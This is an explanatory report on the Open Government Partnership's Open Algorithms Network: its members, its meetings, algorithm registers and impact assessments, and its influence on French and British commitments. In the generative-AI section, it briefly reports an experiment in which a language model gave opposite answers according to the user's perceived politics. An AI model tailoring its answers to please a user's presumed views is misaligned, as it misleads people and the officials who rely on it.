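# The Open Algorithms Network of the Open Government Partnership

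## What the network is and who belongs to it

The Open Algorithms Network is a group of government officials who compare how they make public-sector algorithms more transparent and accountable. Officials take on no duties by joining. The Open Government Partnership (OGP), an international body in which governments and civil society agree on reforms, first convened the group in May 2020 and relaunched it in March 2025 after a period of little activity.

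OGP's own term, "open algorithms", covers more than publishing source code. It also covers listing every algorithm a ministry runs and telling a benefit claimant that software helped to decide the claim. Most of the network's work concerns automated decision-making, which means using an algorithm to make, or help an official make, a decision about a person or organisation. *Open Algorithms*, OGP's account of the first meeting, gives examples ranging from allocating heart transplants to filling vacancies at daycare centres.

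### The Open Government Partnership

Eight governments, including Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States, launched the Open Government Partnership (OGP) in September 2011. OGP now counts more than 70 countries and a growing number of local governments as members. The *OGP Annual Report* (2026), which covers the period to March 2026, reports that Thailand had joined, the United States and Israel had withdrawn, and Georgia was under permanent suspension.

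A member's main job is to make commitments, which are promised reforms that a government and civil society groups write together. A commitment normally sets out a problem, the actions the government will take and the milestones, and outsiders must be able to verify whether the government kept it. For most of OGP's history, every national member bundled its commitments into an action plan that it renewed every few years. In February 2026 OGP's Steering Committee, which includes both governments and civil society, relaxed the rules. OGP's *Updated OGP Action Framework (2026)* summarises the new rules, which make the commitment itself the basic unit. Members may still write action plans, but they may also submit commitments singly or in batches.

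According to the Open Government Partnership's *Updating OGP's Action Framework to be Future Ready and Fit-for-Purpose* (2026), a national government needs only one commitment under way to keep its membership in good standing. If twelve months pass without one, the Support Unit (OGP's staff secretariat) writes to ask about its plans. After two years the country goes on a public watch list, after three it loses its vote, and after four its membership ends. Commitments don't have to involve algorithms, so a country can meet the requirement with anti-corruption commitments alone.

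The Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) is the OGP body that assesses how members design their commitments and what those commitments achieve. For each country, it writes a brief before the government and civil society draft their plan, a review of the finished plan, and a report on results (Open Government Partnership, 2024). Its methods are now being revised to fit the 2026 rules. The IRM is independent of the governments it assesses and can be blunt with them, but it is still part of OGP. An IRM report is therefore stronger evidence of whether an OGP network changed anything than an OGP blog post, but weaker than a finding by a national audit office or an outside researcher. IRM reports also cover commitments rather than peer networks, so they offer at best indirect evidence about this one.

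### Registers and standards

Two instruments come up again and again in the network's work. An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms that a government body uses, with set information about each. The Dutch register is a large example: by February 2026, according to Open Government Partnership's *Public Webinars*, 326 government organisations had published more than 1,300 algorithms in it, and it also recorded the impact assessments behind each system. (An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review of the harm an algorithm could do, which an agency carries out before or during its use.)

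A transparency standard is a fixed template that sets out what an agency must publish about each algorithm. The best-known example among the network's members is the United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government first published in November 2021. The completed templates go in a register.

Both of them describe systems to the public at large. OGP's post on the relaunch, *The Open Algorithms Network is Back!*, distinguishes this from individual-level transparency, which means telling a person that an algorithm was used in their case and how. Someone whose benefit has stopped could read a system's whole register entry and still not know whether that system was used in their case.

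### Why officials wanted to talk in 2020

Two scandals over government algorithms overshadowed the network's first year. In the Netherlands, a government system called System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined personal data from different agencies to flag people for investigation for benefits fraud. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it breached the right to privacy. In England, after the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams, the exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. The algorithm marked many pupils down, and the government abandoned the results in August 2020 after protests.

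Participants at the first meeting could have had only SyRI in mind, because the British exam results came out three months later. OGP's account of that meeting mentions SyRI alongside a pilot immigration programme in New Zealand. *Reflections on the Implementation of Public Sector Algorithmic Policy*, OGP's account of the November meeting, mentions the British case and treats such scandals as both a cause for concern and a chance to raise awareness inside and outside government.

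Scandal was probably only part of the reason. The three governments represented in May 2020 had each included a commitment on algorithms in their action plans for 2018 to 2020, which their officials had to deliver. France's 2016 Law for a Digital Republic imposed transparency duties on public bodies using algorithms, while OGP recorded no legislative framework in either the Netherlands or New Zealand. Officials drafting voluntary guidance in New Zealand therefore had good reason to ask how a legal duty was working in France, and French officials had reason to ask what a government could do without one.

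### Who belongs

OGP has listed the network's participants four times. Two of the lists are in its accounts of the 2020 meetings, and the other two are in the older and current versions of its *Open Algorithms Network* page.

| Date | Who OGP named | What kind of list it is |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | France (Etalab, the state's open-data team), the Association of Municipalities of the Netherlands, New Zealand (Government Chief Data Steward) | Participants in the first exchange |
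| November 2020 | Canada, France, New Zealand, United Kingdom | Participants in one meeting |
| Undated, probably 2021; still online in mid-2024 | Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, New Zealand, Scotland, United Kingdom | Governments the network "currently includes" |
| 2026 | Canada, Chile, Colombia, Estonia, Finland, France, Nigeria, Scotland, United Kingdom, Uruguay | Examples, after the words "such as" |

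The first two lists record who attended a particular call, so a country missing from one may still have been a member. The Netherlands, for example, is missing from the November 2020 list because no Dutch official took part that day. The third list describes membership, but its date is uncertain. In it, OGP wrote that it was about to launch a global study with two research institutes. That study came out in 2021, so the text is probably from that year or a little before. News items beside the list show that OGP still had the page up in the summer of 2024.

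Through the early 2020s, every government on the lists was from a rich country, and all were European except Canada and New Zealand. After both 2020 meetings, OGP wrote that it wanted to bring in governments from other regions. The 2026 list is the first to include any, with Chile, Colombia and Uruguay from Latin America and Nigeria from Africa. Estonia is also new. France is the only country on all four lists.

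The Netherlands and New Zealand no longer appear, but "such as" introduces examples rather than a full list, and there is separate evidence that the full list is longer. In its annual report, OGP named Kenya, which is not one of the ten, among the countries between which the network had arranged peer learning. Tim Davies, an outside speaker, wrote *Open Algorithms Network* (2025) for the British organisation Connected by Data about a session with the network that September. He put the membership at government representatives from over ten countries. His account is useful as a source outside OGP, although he may have been repeating what the organisers said.

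There is some sign that the Netherlands is still involved. A senior policy officer from the Dutch interior ministry spoke at the network's public webinar in February 2026. This does not establish membership, since a Spanish official spoke at the October webinar and Spain is not on any of the lists.

New Zealand's case is less clear. The Open Government Partnership's *New Zealand* page shows it as a member since 2013, now on its fifth action plan, and its Public Service Commission describes that plan as in implementation in *New Zealand's National Action Plans under the Open Government Partnership*. Its officials can therefore join the network if they wish. But the IRM's *New Zealand Action Plan Review 2026-2028* describes all four of the plan's commitments as dealing with integrity and corruption, from whistleblower protection to ministers' and senior officials' conflicts of interest. None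 concerns algorithms. The IRM also found fewer ambitious commitments than in the previous plan. According to the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, in *Open Government Partnership*, officials at the Commission tried to persuade ministers to leave OGP altogether, and ministers refused. This evidence is equally consistent with a government whose attention has moved elsewhere and with a member that OGP did not happen to pick as an example.

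A statement from each government about its own part in the network would settle such questions. The United Kingdom has made one. *OGP UK Co-chair Ministerial Letter of Candidature* (2026), written in September 2025 by the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore to apply for the post of OGP co-chair, lists the network among the thematic areas on which the country works through OGP. The letter confirms, from outside OGP, that the United Kingdom considers itself part of the network. But it does not describe what British officials do there, and a candidate has reason to list as many areas of work as possible.

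### How it works now

OGP called the early network an "informal network of implementing governments", meaning governments already carrying out reforms on algorithms. It met quarterly, and civil society groups and other experts attended when the topic was relevant to them. At the November 2020 meeting, for instance, the officials heard from Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University.

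Since the relaunch, OGP has split the network into two tiers, one for members and one for the public. Any working-level official from an OGP country may become a member if their job involves policy on the public sector's use of algorithms and AI. Applicants fill in a short form and hear back within two weeks. Membership is free, and members do not have to attend anything. They get access to a shared digital platform, where they can ask each other questions and propose topics, and to private small-group or one-to-one conversations. The public tier is a series of webinars, which OGP describes as quarterly, though its list for 2026 has three, in February, June and October.

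Besides the change in format, entry is now easier because a government no longer needs a reform under way. OGP says that some members join on the strength of their work in the field and the "potential for future OGP commitments". Members are also now individual practitioners, whereas the older page listed governments, as a coalition would. Under the present rules, Uruguay's membership may mean little more than that one or two Uruguayan officials signed up, possibly without their minister having heard of the network.

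Keeping the sessions closed is the more debatable choice. OGP argues that practitioners will talk freely about what went wrong only if nobody is taking notes for publication, which is plausible, since officials rarely advertise a failed pilot. But closed sessions fit a little awkwardly with OGP's founding method of having governments and civil society work together, and outsiders cannot check whether the frank exchanges take place or lead anywhere. Civil society can still take part by invitation, much as in 2020. Davies and a colleague, Lucia Errandonea of the group Participation AI, used their September 2025 session to present draft principles on public participation in AI procurement and to collect officials' comments. OGP does not list that session among its public webinars, so it was presumably for members.

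### Who runs it and who pays

The Support Unit convenes the network, according to OGP's *Open Algorithms Blog Series*. Who pays for it is less clear, because OGP's annual report gives no separate figure for the network. OGP as a whole spent about $12.3 million in the year to March 2026. Contributions from member governments covered just under a third of that, grants from aid agencies and multilateral bodies nearly as much, and foundations about a fifth. OGP's global programmes department, which most likely runs the network, cost about $1.15 million. Because the network operates through video calls and a shared platform, it presumably accounts for a small part of that, mostly in staff time.

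The United Kingdom is one of OGP's larger backers. Elmore's letter mentions a recent grant of £3.5 million to help OGP's partners with digital governance reforms, but does not connect it to the network. In October 2026 the UK also began a one-year term as OGP's lead government co-chair, which lets it choose themes for the partnership. It previewed its plans in June 2026. The emerging agenda then was democracy and civic space, with information integrity, participation and anti-corruption running through it, according to the minutes in Open Government Partnership's *Steering Committee Meeting* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Open Government that Delivers* (2026) sets out the final version under five headings: civil society and civic space, public participation, information integrity, corruption and illicit finance, and renewing the partnership itself.

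None of the five mentions algorithms or AI, though work on either could fall under participation or information integrity. *Towards Open, Resilient and Prosperous Futures*, an open letter by OGP's chief executive, Aidan Eyakuze, for the partnership's fifteenth anniversary, counts algorithmic accountability among the "frontier" work that members are doing. The network has not had to wait for the co-chairs so far. The Support Unit held its October webinar, on generative AI, ten days after the British priorities came out.

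## What the meetings discussed and produced

The public record shows ten meetings and webinars between May 2020 and October 2026. OGP wrote up nine of them, usually in a post that lists a few lessons from the discussion and rarely attributes views to particular officials. The account of the September 2025 session comes from Davies, who presented at it.

| Date | Event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Online exchange between officials | Public understanding, training, bias, international standards |
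| November 2020 | Online meeting | Scope of policies, how binding to make them, coordination between agencies |
| June 2021 | Roundtable at RightsCon, a digital rights conference | Experience with transparency and public engagement |
| May 2022 | Meeting during Open Gov Week | Impact assessments and human rights |
| Undated, probably late 2022 | Meeting co-chaired by Canada | Gender, inclusion and AI |
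| March 2025 | Relaunch meeting | Individual-level transparency |
| September 2025 | Session with members | Public participation in AI procurement |
| February 2026 | Public webinar | Impact assessments |
| June 2026 | Public webinar | Public participation |
| October 2026 | Public webinar | Generative AI |

The RightsCon roundtable included officials and campaigners from outside the network as well as members. The only record of the undated meeting is an Open Government Partnership (OGP) post on gender and AI from 24 January 2023. *Three Recommendations for More Inclusive and Equitable AI in the Public Sector* mentions the "last" network meeting but gives no date for it. Estonia and Norway took part, although OGP's older page listed neither as a member.

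There are records of five network meetings between May 2020 and January 2023, or six counting an undated workshop that members held for a research study. A quarterly schedule would have meant about eleven. There are records of five more from March 2025 to October 2026, when a quarterly schedule would have meant seven. OGP never promised to write up every meeting, so some unrecorded ones may have taken place.

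The long gap in the middle is harder to explain that way. OGP's *Open Algorithms Blog Series* has no post between 24 January 2023 and 18 April 2025. In the summer of 2024, OGP's older network page still said that the network "convenes quarterly", but OGP's later announcement that the network was "back" suggests that it had stopped. OGP has not said why. It had not dropped the subject. *From Estonia with Tech*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group, describes a session on public-sector algorithms at OGP's 2023 summit in Tallinn, with a British official among the speakers, but does not present it as a network meeting. Officials' calendars or invitations, released under freedom of information laws, would show whether the network met during the gap.

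### Deciding what counts as an algorithm

Officials drafting a policy on algorithms have to decide which ones it covers, since the term includes both a spreadsheet formula that ranks housing applicants and a neural network that reads medical scans. In November 2020, according to OGP, the group thought it more effective to base rules on the impact of a decision than on the technology behind it. AI is hard to define, and participants noted that several policies avoid the problem by using "automated decision-making" as the umbrella term.

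New Zealand had already taken this approach. data.govt.nz's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* sets out a voluntary pledge for government agencies. The pledge deliberately has no technical definition of an algorithm, because the government believes a very simple algorithm can do as much harm as a complex one. Agencies instead use a matrix to rate the likelihood and severity of unintended harm, and concentrate on uses where the resulting risk is high or critical, which excludes most routine business rules.

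The drawback is that someone has to judge an algorithm's impact before any rule applies, and in New Zealand the agency running the algorithm makes that judgment. The law firm Buddle Findlay, in *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms*, calls this self-assessment a notable feature of the charter. Vague definitions are also a problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, in *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), found substantial confusion within agencies about whether they had to comply with a policy.

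The researchers nevertheless favoured a broad definition covering any system that automates, aids or replaces human decision-making. Some rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply only to "solely automated" decisions, so it is unclear whether they apply when an official approves a machine's suggestion. The researchers also warned against rigid tiers of high and low risk, because a supposedly low-risk system may operate without anyone checking it.

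Specialists also use terms inconsistently. Penicaud, Domagala and Chignard, in research on France and the United Kingdom, used "open algorithms", "algorithmic transparency" and "algorithmic accountability" interchangeably. Open Government Partnership's *Making Algorithms Accountable to Citizens* reports that participants at RightsCon complained that governments in different places used words such as "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" to mean different things.

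### Law, policy or pledge

The November 2020 meeting also compared three ways of getting agencies to act. France relied on its 2016 Law for a Digital Republic, under which public bodies should publish online a list of the algorithms they use to make decisions that affect citizens. According to OGP, French bodies must also tell people when an algorithm has made or supported a decision about them. Etalab's job was therefore to help agencies meet these existing duties, which it did through written guidance and a working group that included local governments.

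Canada's Treasury Board, which oversees the federal government's finances and operations, issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making that federal departments must follow. According to the Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the directive took effect in April 2019 and targeted administrative decisions on services to outside clients, such as employment insurance. Departments must complete and publish an impact assessment, give notice before a decision and an explanation afterwards, test their data for unintended bias, and release source code where appropriate. Under the 2021 text, the government keeps the right to access and test proprietary components of purchased software when an audit requires it.

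New Zealand's charter, released in July 2020, is voluntary for agencies. Signatories promise to explain clearly how algorithms inform their decisions, consult the people affected, manage bias and give people a way to challenge a decision. They also promise to include a Māori perspective in the development and use of algorithms. By November 2020, 26 agencies had signed. Buddle Findlay points out that no new authority monitors whether they keep their promises.

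OGP recorded no conclusion about which model worked best. The argument for policies and pledges was that they were faster, because governments could try things out before parliament had settled on a law. The 2021 study leans towards binding law, backed by sanctions, as the surer way to get consistent enforcement. But it acknowledges that legislation is slow and depends on political will, and that keen officials can't bring it about by themselves.

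New Zealand civil society groups have pressed for the charter to become law, and the number of signatories gives their case some support. *Lessons learned one year on*, a summary of an independent review by the consultancy Taylor Fry, counted 27 signatories, more than half of New Zealand's government agencies, and found almost universal support for the charter. The government's page now lists 29. The charter gained 26 signatories in its first four months and a net three in the years since, so it had probably reached most of the willing agencies early. The count doesn't show what the signatories actually did.

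Whichever model a government chose, it had to decide who was responsible. In November 2020, officials described services in which one department collects the data and another uses it, and asked where in that chain responsibility should fall. They had also learned that IT departments could not do the work alone and needed lawyers, privacy specialists and designers. They reported a perception that spending on transparency came at the expense of innovation.

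### Impact assessments

Canada and the Netherlands presented quite different tools for judging an algorithm's possible harm. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment rates each project from level I (little or no impact) to level IV (very high impact). The level determines how much notice, explanation, peer review, staff training and human oversight the project needs. *Algorithms and Human Rights*, the Open Government Partnership's account of the 2022 meeting, lists the areas the assessment covers: rights and freedoms, health and wellbeing, economic interests and the sustainability of ecosystems.

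In the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, an agency considering an algorithm discusses why it wants one, what data it will use and how it will run the system, and then examines the likely effect on specific human rights. It must consult stakeholders and weigh the trade-offs before deciding whether and how to go ahead.

*AI Governance on the Ground*, a World Privacy Forum report, says that Canadian departments including Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have used the country's tool to assess their systems, and that the results are public. This is better than the usual practice described in the 2021 study, in which agencies assessed themselves internally and often published nothing. Publishing everything is difficult, however. Canada's directive requires bias testing, but OGP notes that testing for bias against a small demographic group may require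 sensitive data about its members, and that releasing the results could put their privacy at risk.

According to Open Government Partnership's *Open Algorithms Network Public Webinars*, Dutch agencies had carried out 500 impact assessments by February 2026, while the register held more than 1,300 algorithms, so fewer than two in five algorithms can have had one. Of the 500, 304 were data protection assessments, which the GDPR already requires for high-risk uses of personal data. Some of the remaining algorithms may be too minor to need an assessment.

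At the February 2026 webinar, Marlena Wisniak, a lawyer at ECNL, questioned whether completing an assessment achieves much in itself. Wisniak argued that assessments depend on the good faith of the people who build and use a system, and that an agency can write one "in a way that obscures negative impacts" and so lend legitimacy to a harmful system. Wisniak considered an assessment meaningful only if it left room to abandon the project. According to OGP's description, the Dutch tool explicitly includes the question of whether to abandon a project, whereas Canada's mainly determines which safeguards a project needs. The best answer to Wisniak would be a case in which an assessment stopped a project, but OGP's summaries mention none from either country.

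Jonathan Macdonald of Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat was concerned that systems change after they are assessed, and said agencies should keep checking whether a system still meets their requirements. The Secretariat was revising its tool to handle generative AI and to reduce the requirements for low-impact projects, hoping that more departments would comply.

### Bringing in the public

Involving outsiders is one remedy for self-serving assessments, but few governments had done much of this by 2021. Most of the policies in the joint study had no formal means of involving the public in their design or use. Officials often saw the technical nature of algorithms as the obstacle. At the 2022 meeting, ECNL presented a review suggesting they were wrong, because people can discuss how an algorithm will affect their lives without knowing how it works.

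The June 2026 webinar covered the clearest case in the network's record of public input changing a system, though it comes from the United States, which has left OGP. San José, California, had a project to put AI cameras on city vehicles to detect potholes and illegal dumping, as well as encampments and vehicles that people were living in. At feedback sessions held by Data & Society, an American research institute, residents objected that the system would criminalise homelessness without addressing its causes. The project then shifted towards road safety. OGP's account rests on a talk by Meg Young, who works at the institute, and could usefully be checked against the city's own records.

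OGP does not report that either of the other two cases changed a decision. The Scottish Government asked children aged eight to twelve about fairness, bias and privacy in AI, and the project produced reports and a set of "calls to action". In Nigeria, a group convened by the government and civil society organisations produced a toolkit that communities can use to help set the criteria for judging government technology.

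Procurement reached the agenda much later. OGP named it as a topic for future discussion after both 2020 meetings, but the first recorded session on it was in September 2025. The draft principles discussed there were launched on 6 October at a fringe event of OGP's global summit (Davies, 2025, *Open Government, AI Procurement & Public Participation (OGP Summit Fringe Event)*). Davies does not say whether the officials' comments changed the principles, but comparing the draft with the final text might show this.

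### Telling the person affected

The relaunch meeting in March 2025 was about individual-level transparency. The law required France's digital affairs directorate (DINUM) to tell people that an algorithm had played a part in a decision, how it had been used and what rights they had. The full legal notice was too long and too expensive to send by text message. With help from specialists in behavioural science and plain language, DINUM replaced it with a short text message that links to the details online.

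OGP calls this approach innovative, and it does show the information to people who would never look for it. But OGP describes a test and gives no results. One could judge whether it worked from the share of recipients who opened the link, or who understood from the message that they could contest the decision.

Estonia's Data Tracker lets people log in to a portal and see which of their data a public authority accessed, who accessed it and for what purpose. It also shows when one agency asks for data that a person originally gave to another, which is useful because Estonian agencies share data so that people need to supply it only once. As OGP describes it, the tool tracks the use of data but not the decisions made with them, so somebody could learn that the tax office had opened their file without learning how an algorithm had scored them.

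Officials often worry that openness will help people cheat the system or will expose private data. OGP answers that governments now disclose so little that they could disclose much more before either risk arose. The 2021 study offers some support from New York, where experts told the city council that proposed disclosures about police surveillance were not nearly detailed enough to help anyone evade it. But the French notices avoid these risks partly by leaving out the specific criteria behind a decision, which may be what someone challenging the decision wants to know.

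More detailed documentation doesn't always help either. *Algorithmic accountability needs meaningful public participation*, a Computer Weekly news report on the study, quotes the study's account of a meticulously documented algorithmic system. The agency using the system found the documents too long and technical to use.

### Generative AI

The network was silent through most of ChatGPT's first two years, and generative AI did not become the main subject of one of its public sessions until October 2026. By then officials were using such tools to search for information, transcribe, translate and summarise. Because a summary is not itself a decision, a policy written around "automated decision-making" can easily fail to cover it, even when an official relies on the summary to refuse a claim.

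OGP's summary of the session concludes that audits, impact assessments and transparency rules remain essential but need adapting to generative systems, which change over time, may give different answers to the same question, and influence how officials think before they decide anything. That influence weakens the standard safeguard of having a person approve the output. Michele Loi, an independent researcher, described an experiment in which a language model gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it took the user to be left-leaning or right-leaning. An official checking either answer for factual errors might find none. OGP does not name the model or say how many questions Loi tried, so the experiment illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

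Another weakness is that existing rules tend to apply only when an agency buys or formally launches a system. Staff may already be using a chatbot unofficially by then, and a pilot can become permanent without a formal launch. Speakers wanted evaluation to start earlier and agencies to ask first whether they needed generative AI at all.

Rubén Vela Izquierdo, from the Spanish ministry responsible for justice, described keeping the task small by having legal experts write templates. The AI tool then fills gaps in them with structured information instead of drafting whole judgments. Divij Joshi of the think tank ODI Global said pooling evaluations of AI systems could make oversight more consistent, and cited the British transparency standard, DINUM and Singapore's government technology agency as examples of capacity that ministries share. OGP also concluded from the session that governments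 depend on suppliers whose decisions they can barely influence, and that stronger procurement arrangements could help. Vela Izquierdo was the only government official among the three speakers, so the session's conclusions draw more on expert opinion than on members' experience.

### The 2021 study and the other outputs

Joshi had also been lead researcher on the 2021 study, which remains the most substantial work by people and organisations connected to the network. The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership commissioned it as the first cross-country comparison of how governments were carrying out algorithmic accountability policies. The team built a database of more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments, reviewed earlier research, and interviewed decision-makers and members of civil society in Britain, Canada, Chile, France, the Netherlands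 and New Zealand, and in the cities of Amsterdam and New York.

The researchers sorted the policies into eight types, including non-binding principles, bans, audits, rights of appeal and conditions in procurement contracts. They identified six factors that help a policy work: binding legal incentives, clear definitions, a sensible scope, information suited to its audience, public participation and coordination between agencies. Several of these factors had already come up in the network's 2020 meetings.

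The overlap arose because network members contributed to the study. They commented on the work at a workshop, and some joined the RightsCon roundtable that also fed into it. The acknowledgements single out the governments of Canada, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, all of which were in the network. The study is therefore a good record of what these officials had learned, but not independent confirmation that they were right. It also advises policymakers to use peer-learning networks, and one of the organisations behind the study runs such a network.

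The researchers did not try to establish whether the policies worked, because most were only two or three years old, and they described the evidence on impact as limited. They also acknowledged that the study concentrates on Europe and North America, lacks perspectives from the Global South, and leaves out pressure from journalists, whistleblowers and community organisers, except where that pressure affected how agencies carried out a policy.

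The network's other public outputs are blog posts, recordings and short summaries, with no common standard, register template or shared impact assessment among them. After the May 2020 exchange, OGP offered to review existing international standards with partners if there was enough interest. Its December 2020 post on the November meeting listed standards among the topics for 2021, but no such review appears among the outputs. The closest the network comes to a joint position is the January 2023 post, in which OGP presents three recommendations in the members' name. They advise governments to open their automation plans to the public, assess systems for bias early in the design, and use open data while protecting privacy. Even these recommendations are loosely worded, saying that members "may seek opportunities" to adopt transparency measures "where possible".

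## Whether the network shaped members' action plan commitments

The weakest sign of the network's influence is that a government made a commitment on algorithms after joining, because governments have taken up the subject with or without the network. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 report that counted 69 active public repositories of algorithms worldwide. The United States has never appeared on OGP's lists of the network's participants, yet an executive order and a federal law required its agencies to list their uses of AI. That inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025.

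A commitment that names the network is better evidence, though a ministry can also cite an international group to support a decision it had already made. An official's thanks are also some evidence, although participants are usually polite about the organizers. The most convincing evidence would be a draft commitment that changed after a meeting, in line with the discussion there. Finding one would require dated drafts or interviews with the people who wrote them.

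| Member and plan | Promise | Link to the network | Assessment or reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018–2020 | Make public algorithms and source code more transparent | Predates it | IRM: more potential than the 2021 commitment |
| Netherlands, 2018–2020 | "Open Algorithms" | Predates it | OGP: brought 150 people together to discuss government algorithms |
| New Zealand, 2018–2020 | Review government use of algorithms | Predates it | OGP: government published a stocktake in October 2018 |
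| Netherlands, 2020 | Open algorithms, with more focus on oversight | OGP reported it after the first exchange | OGP: aims to improve on the 2018 commitment |
| France, 2021–2023 | Help ministries build algorithm registers | After joining; text names the network | IRM: limited completion, no notable early results |
| United Kingdom, 2021–2023 | Look into ways to challenge decisions | After joining; text does not name the network | IRM: complete, no notable early results |
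| Scotland, plan current in 2025 | Something similar to the British transparency standard | On OGP's lists; order of events unclear | OGP: describes the promise, not its results |
| Netherlands, updated plan, 2026 | Three "Open Algorithms" commitments | Took part from 2020 | OGP: channels for citizens' feedback in development |
| Spain, plan current in 2026 | Inclusive digital rights where public bodies use AI | Not on OGP's lists | OGP: covers AI templates in the justice sector |

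### The promises that came first

The first exchange, in May 2020, brought together three governments that had already made commitments on algorithms. The Dutch commitment was titled "Open Algorithms", so even the network's name may have come from a member.

According to data.govt.nz's *The OGP Leadership Network Pilot*, OGP invited New Zealand's statistics agency, Stats NZ, and the campaign group Transparency International New Zealand to join a separate pilot "Leaders Network", mainly because of the country's algorithm charter. They were to share their expertise with other OGP members attempting similar reforms. New Zealand's advice could have reached other governments through this pilot rather than the Open Algorithms Network, which makes it harder to credit either group with a later reform.

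The first commitment the network could have influenced came from the Netherlands. Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic Transparency in France, Netherlands and New Zealand*, an extract from its 2020 annual report, describes a "recently submitted" Dutch commitment that followed the 2018 one and focused more on oversight. The group had discussed oversight in May, when it considered how standards could work better alongside a professional accountability body and a complaints process.

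But Dutch interest in oversight was older than that. The Open Government Partnership notes that researchers studied the oversight of government algorithms in 2019 and that the national audit office began its own investigation in February 2020, the month of the SyRI ruling. These pressures could easily explain the change even if the video call had no influence.

### France's algorithm registers

The clearest trace of the network is in France's action plan for 2021 to 2023. The Open Government Partnership's *Build public algorithm registers (FR0094)* records a promise by the digital affairs directorate, DINUM, to help ministries and central government departments list the algorithms they use. It says that France belongs to the network, names four other members and links to OGP's posts on both 2020 meetings. It also cites the June 2021 RightsCon workshop and mentions French contacts with organisations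 in Britain, Chile and New Zealand that were exploring registers and standards for them. French officials evidently added at least some of these references themselves, since the French government's original version, *Réaliser l'inventaire des algorithmes publics*, also cites OGP's blog and the workshop.

The text of France's commitment shows fairly little influence from the network. France's membership appears under "additional information", next to a description of the country's legal framework as "trailblazing". The duty to list algorithms came from French law, and Etalab had developed the prototype register with ministries and local authorities. One of the OGP posts cited describes Etalab's own approach. The network clearly gave French officials contacts and an audience, but they don't mention in the text doing anything differently after hearing from another country.

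The IRM's *Action Plan Review* (2022) of the French plan found that the commitment had no "open government lens", meaning that it contained no action that would clearly increase transparency, participation or accountability. The likely reason is that, although the commitment concerned public registers, DINUM promised only to start work on them by March 2022 and to carry out an interim evaluation by the end of that year. Neither milestone required a ministry to publish anything, and the commitment's text describes publishing the registers as difficult at the time.

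The IRM also rated the commitment's potential for results as unclear, and lower than in previous plans. It thought the reform could still be ambitious if the government created a centralised public register, worked with civil society and explained algorithms in terms the public could understand. It also suggested publishing progress reports and letting citizens ask how agencies used algorithms.

Little of this had happened by the end of the plan. In its *Results Report* (2025) on France, the IRM recorded limited completion and no notable early results. Ministries had published roadmaps, which the IRM accepted as the beginning of a register. But the government reported that the milestones were late and the register was unfinished, and the IRM received no evidence of an evaluation.

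The IRM may have found no notable results partly because the commitment lacked an open government lens, the reason it gives for several other such ratings in the same report. The unfinished work is harder to excuse, since France fully or substantially completed 48 of the plan's 59 commitments and the registers were among the 11 that fell short. France completed a separate commitment to put government source code on a single website, but the IRM found no notable results there either, observing that the site digitised information previously in a PDF.

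Some of the problems affected the whole plan, and advice from officials in Canada or New Zealand could hardly have fixed them. The plan spread its commitments across 21 institutions, took many of them from existing projects, and lacked the staff and resources for proper monitoring. Civil society did not see a draft before the government published the final version.

### Challenging decisions in the United Kingdom

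The British commitment for the same period had a different aim, which Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability (UK0100)* describes as giving people clear and effective ways to challenge decisions that officials make with the help of algorithms. Das and colleagues cite research covering 72 countries which found that registers rarely ask for information about appeals.

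The IRM's *Action Plan Review* (2022) of the UK plan attributes the emphasis on accountability to British civil society. After a meeting in December 2020, government and civil society formed working groups on several themes, including data ethics. Under the draft commitment on algorithms, the government would map the existing legal requirements for appeal mechanisms and share the results with the public. The draft went to ministers for approval in late 2021, and the version that came back required officials only to "gauge the feasibility" of mapping the requirements. The approval process gave officials no opportunity to explain the change to civil society.

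This is the best-documented change to any commitment in the table, and the IRM traces it to ministerial approval, not to a network meeting. It also shows that a peer network's influence is limited, because the officials who attend may bring back good ideas but do not have the final say on the plan.

In August 2022, the IRM advised that the United Kingdom "should leverage its involvement" in the network to learn from other countries. This suggests the IRM saw an opportunity that officials had yet to use fully for this commitment. The network's long gap in recorded activity began only a few months later.

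The IRM eventually marked the commitment as complete, with no notable early results. Officials had done the scoping work while preparing a data protection bill, and decided not to include appeal mechanisms in the bill while the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) was still a pilot. The second milestone was to research what the public knew and thought about existing ways of holding agencies to account. The IRM accepted as evidence the completion of the ATRS, an open call for feedback, and roundtables with around 100 private-sector representatives. This was generous, since roundtables with companies are a poor way to learn whether members of the public know how to appeal a decision, such as the refusal of a benefit.

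The IRM's *Results Report* (2024) on the United Kingdom cited the commitment as an example of vague milestones, because the government had recognised the need for a mapping study without explicitly promising to act on the findings.

The next British plan, for 2023 to 2025, no longer covered algorithms. Its four commitments were on procurement, aid and anti-corruption work. The IRM's *Action Plan Review* (2024) attributes this narrow scope mainly to a lack of time and resources. It says there was strong demand for action on digital governance, but participants thought the time was wrong and deferred the topic to the seventh plan. Belonging to the network had not been enough to keep algorithms in the plan, although the network was apparently inactive by then.

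### The action plan and the British standard

OGP has nonetheless credited the 2021–2023 plan with a much larger success. *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, a later OGP case study, describes the ATRS as "the result" of the government's commitment to algorithmic transparency in that plan.

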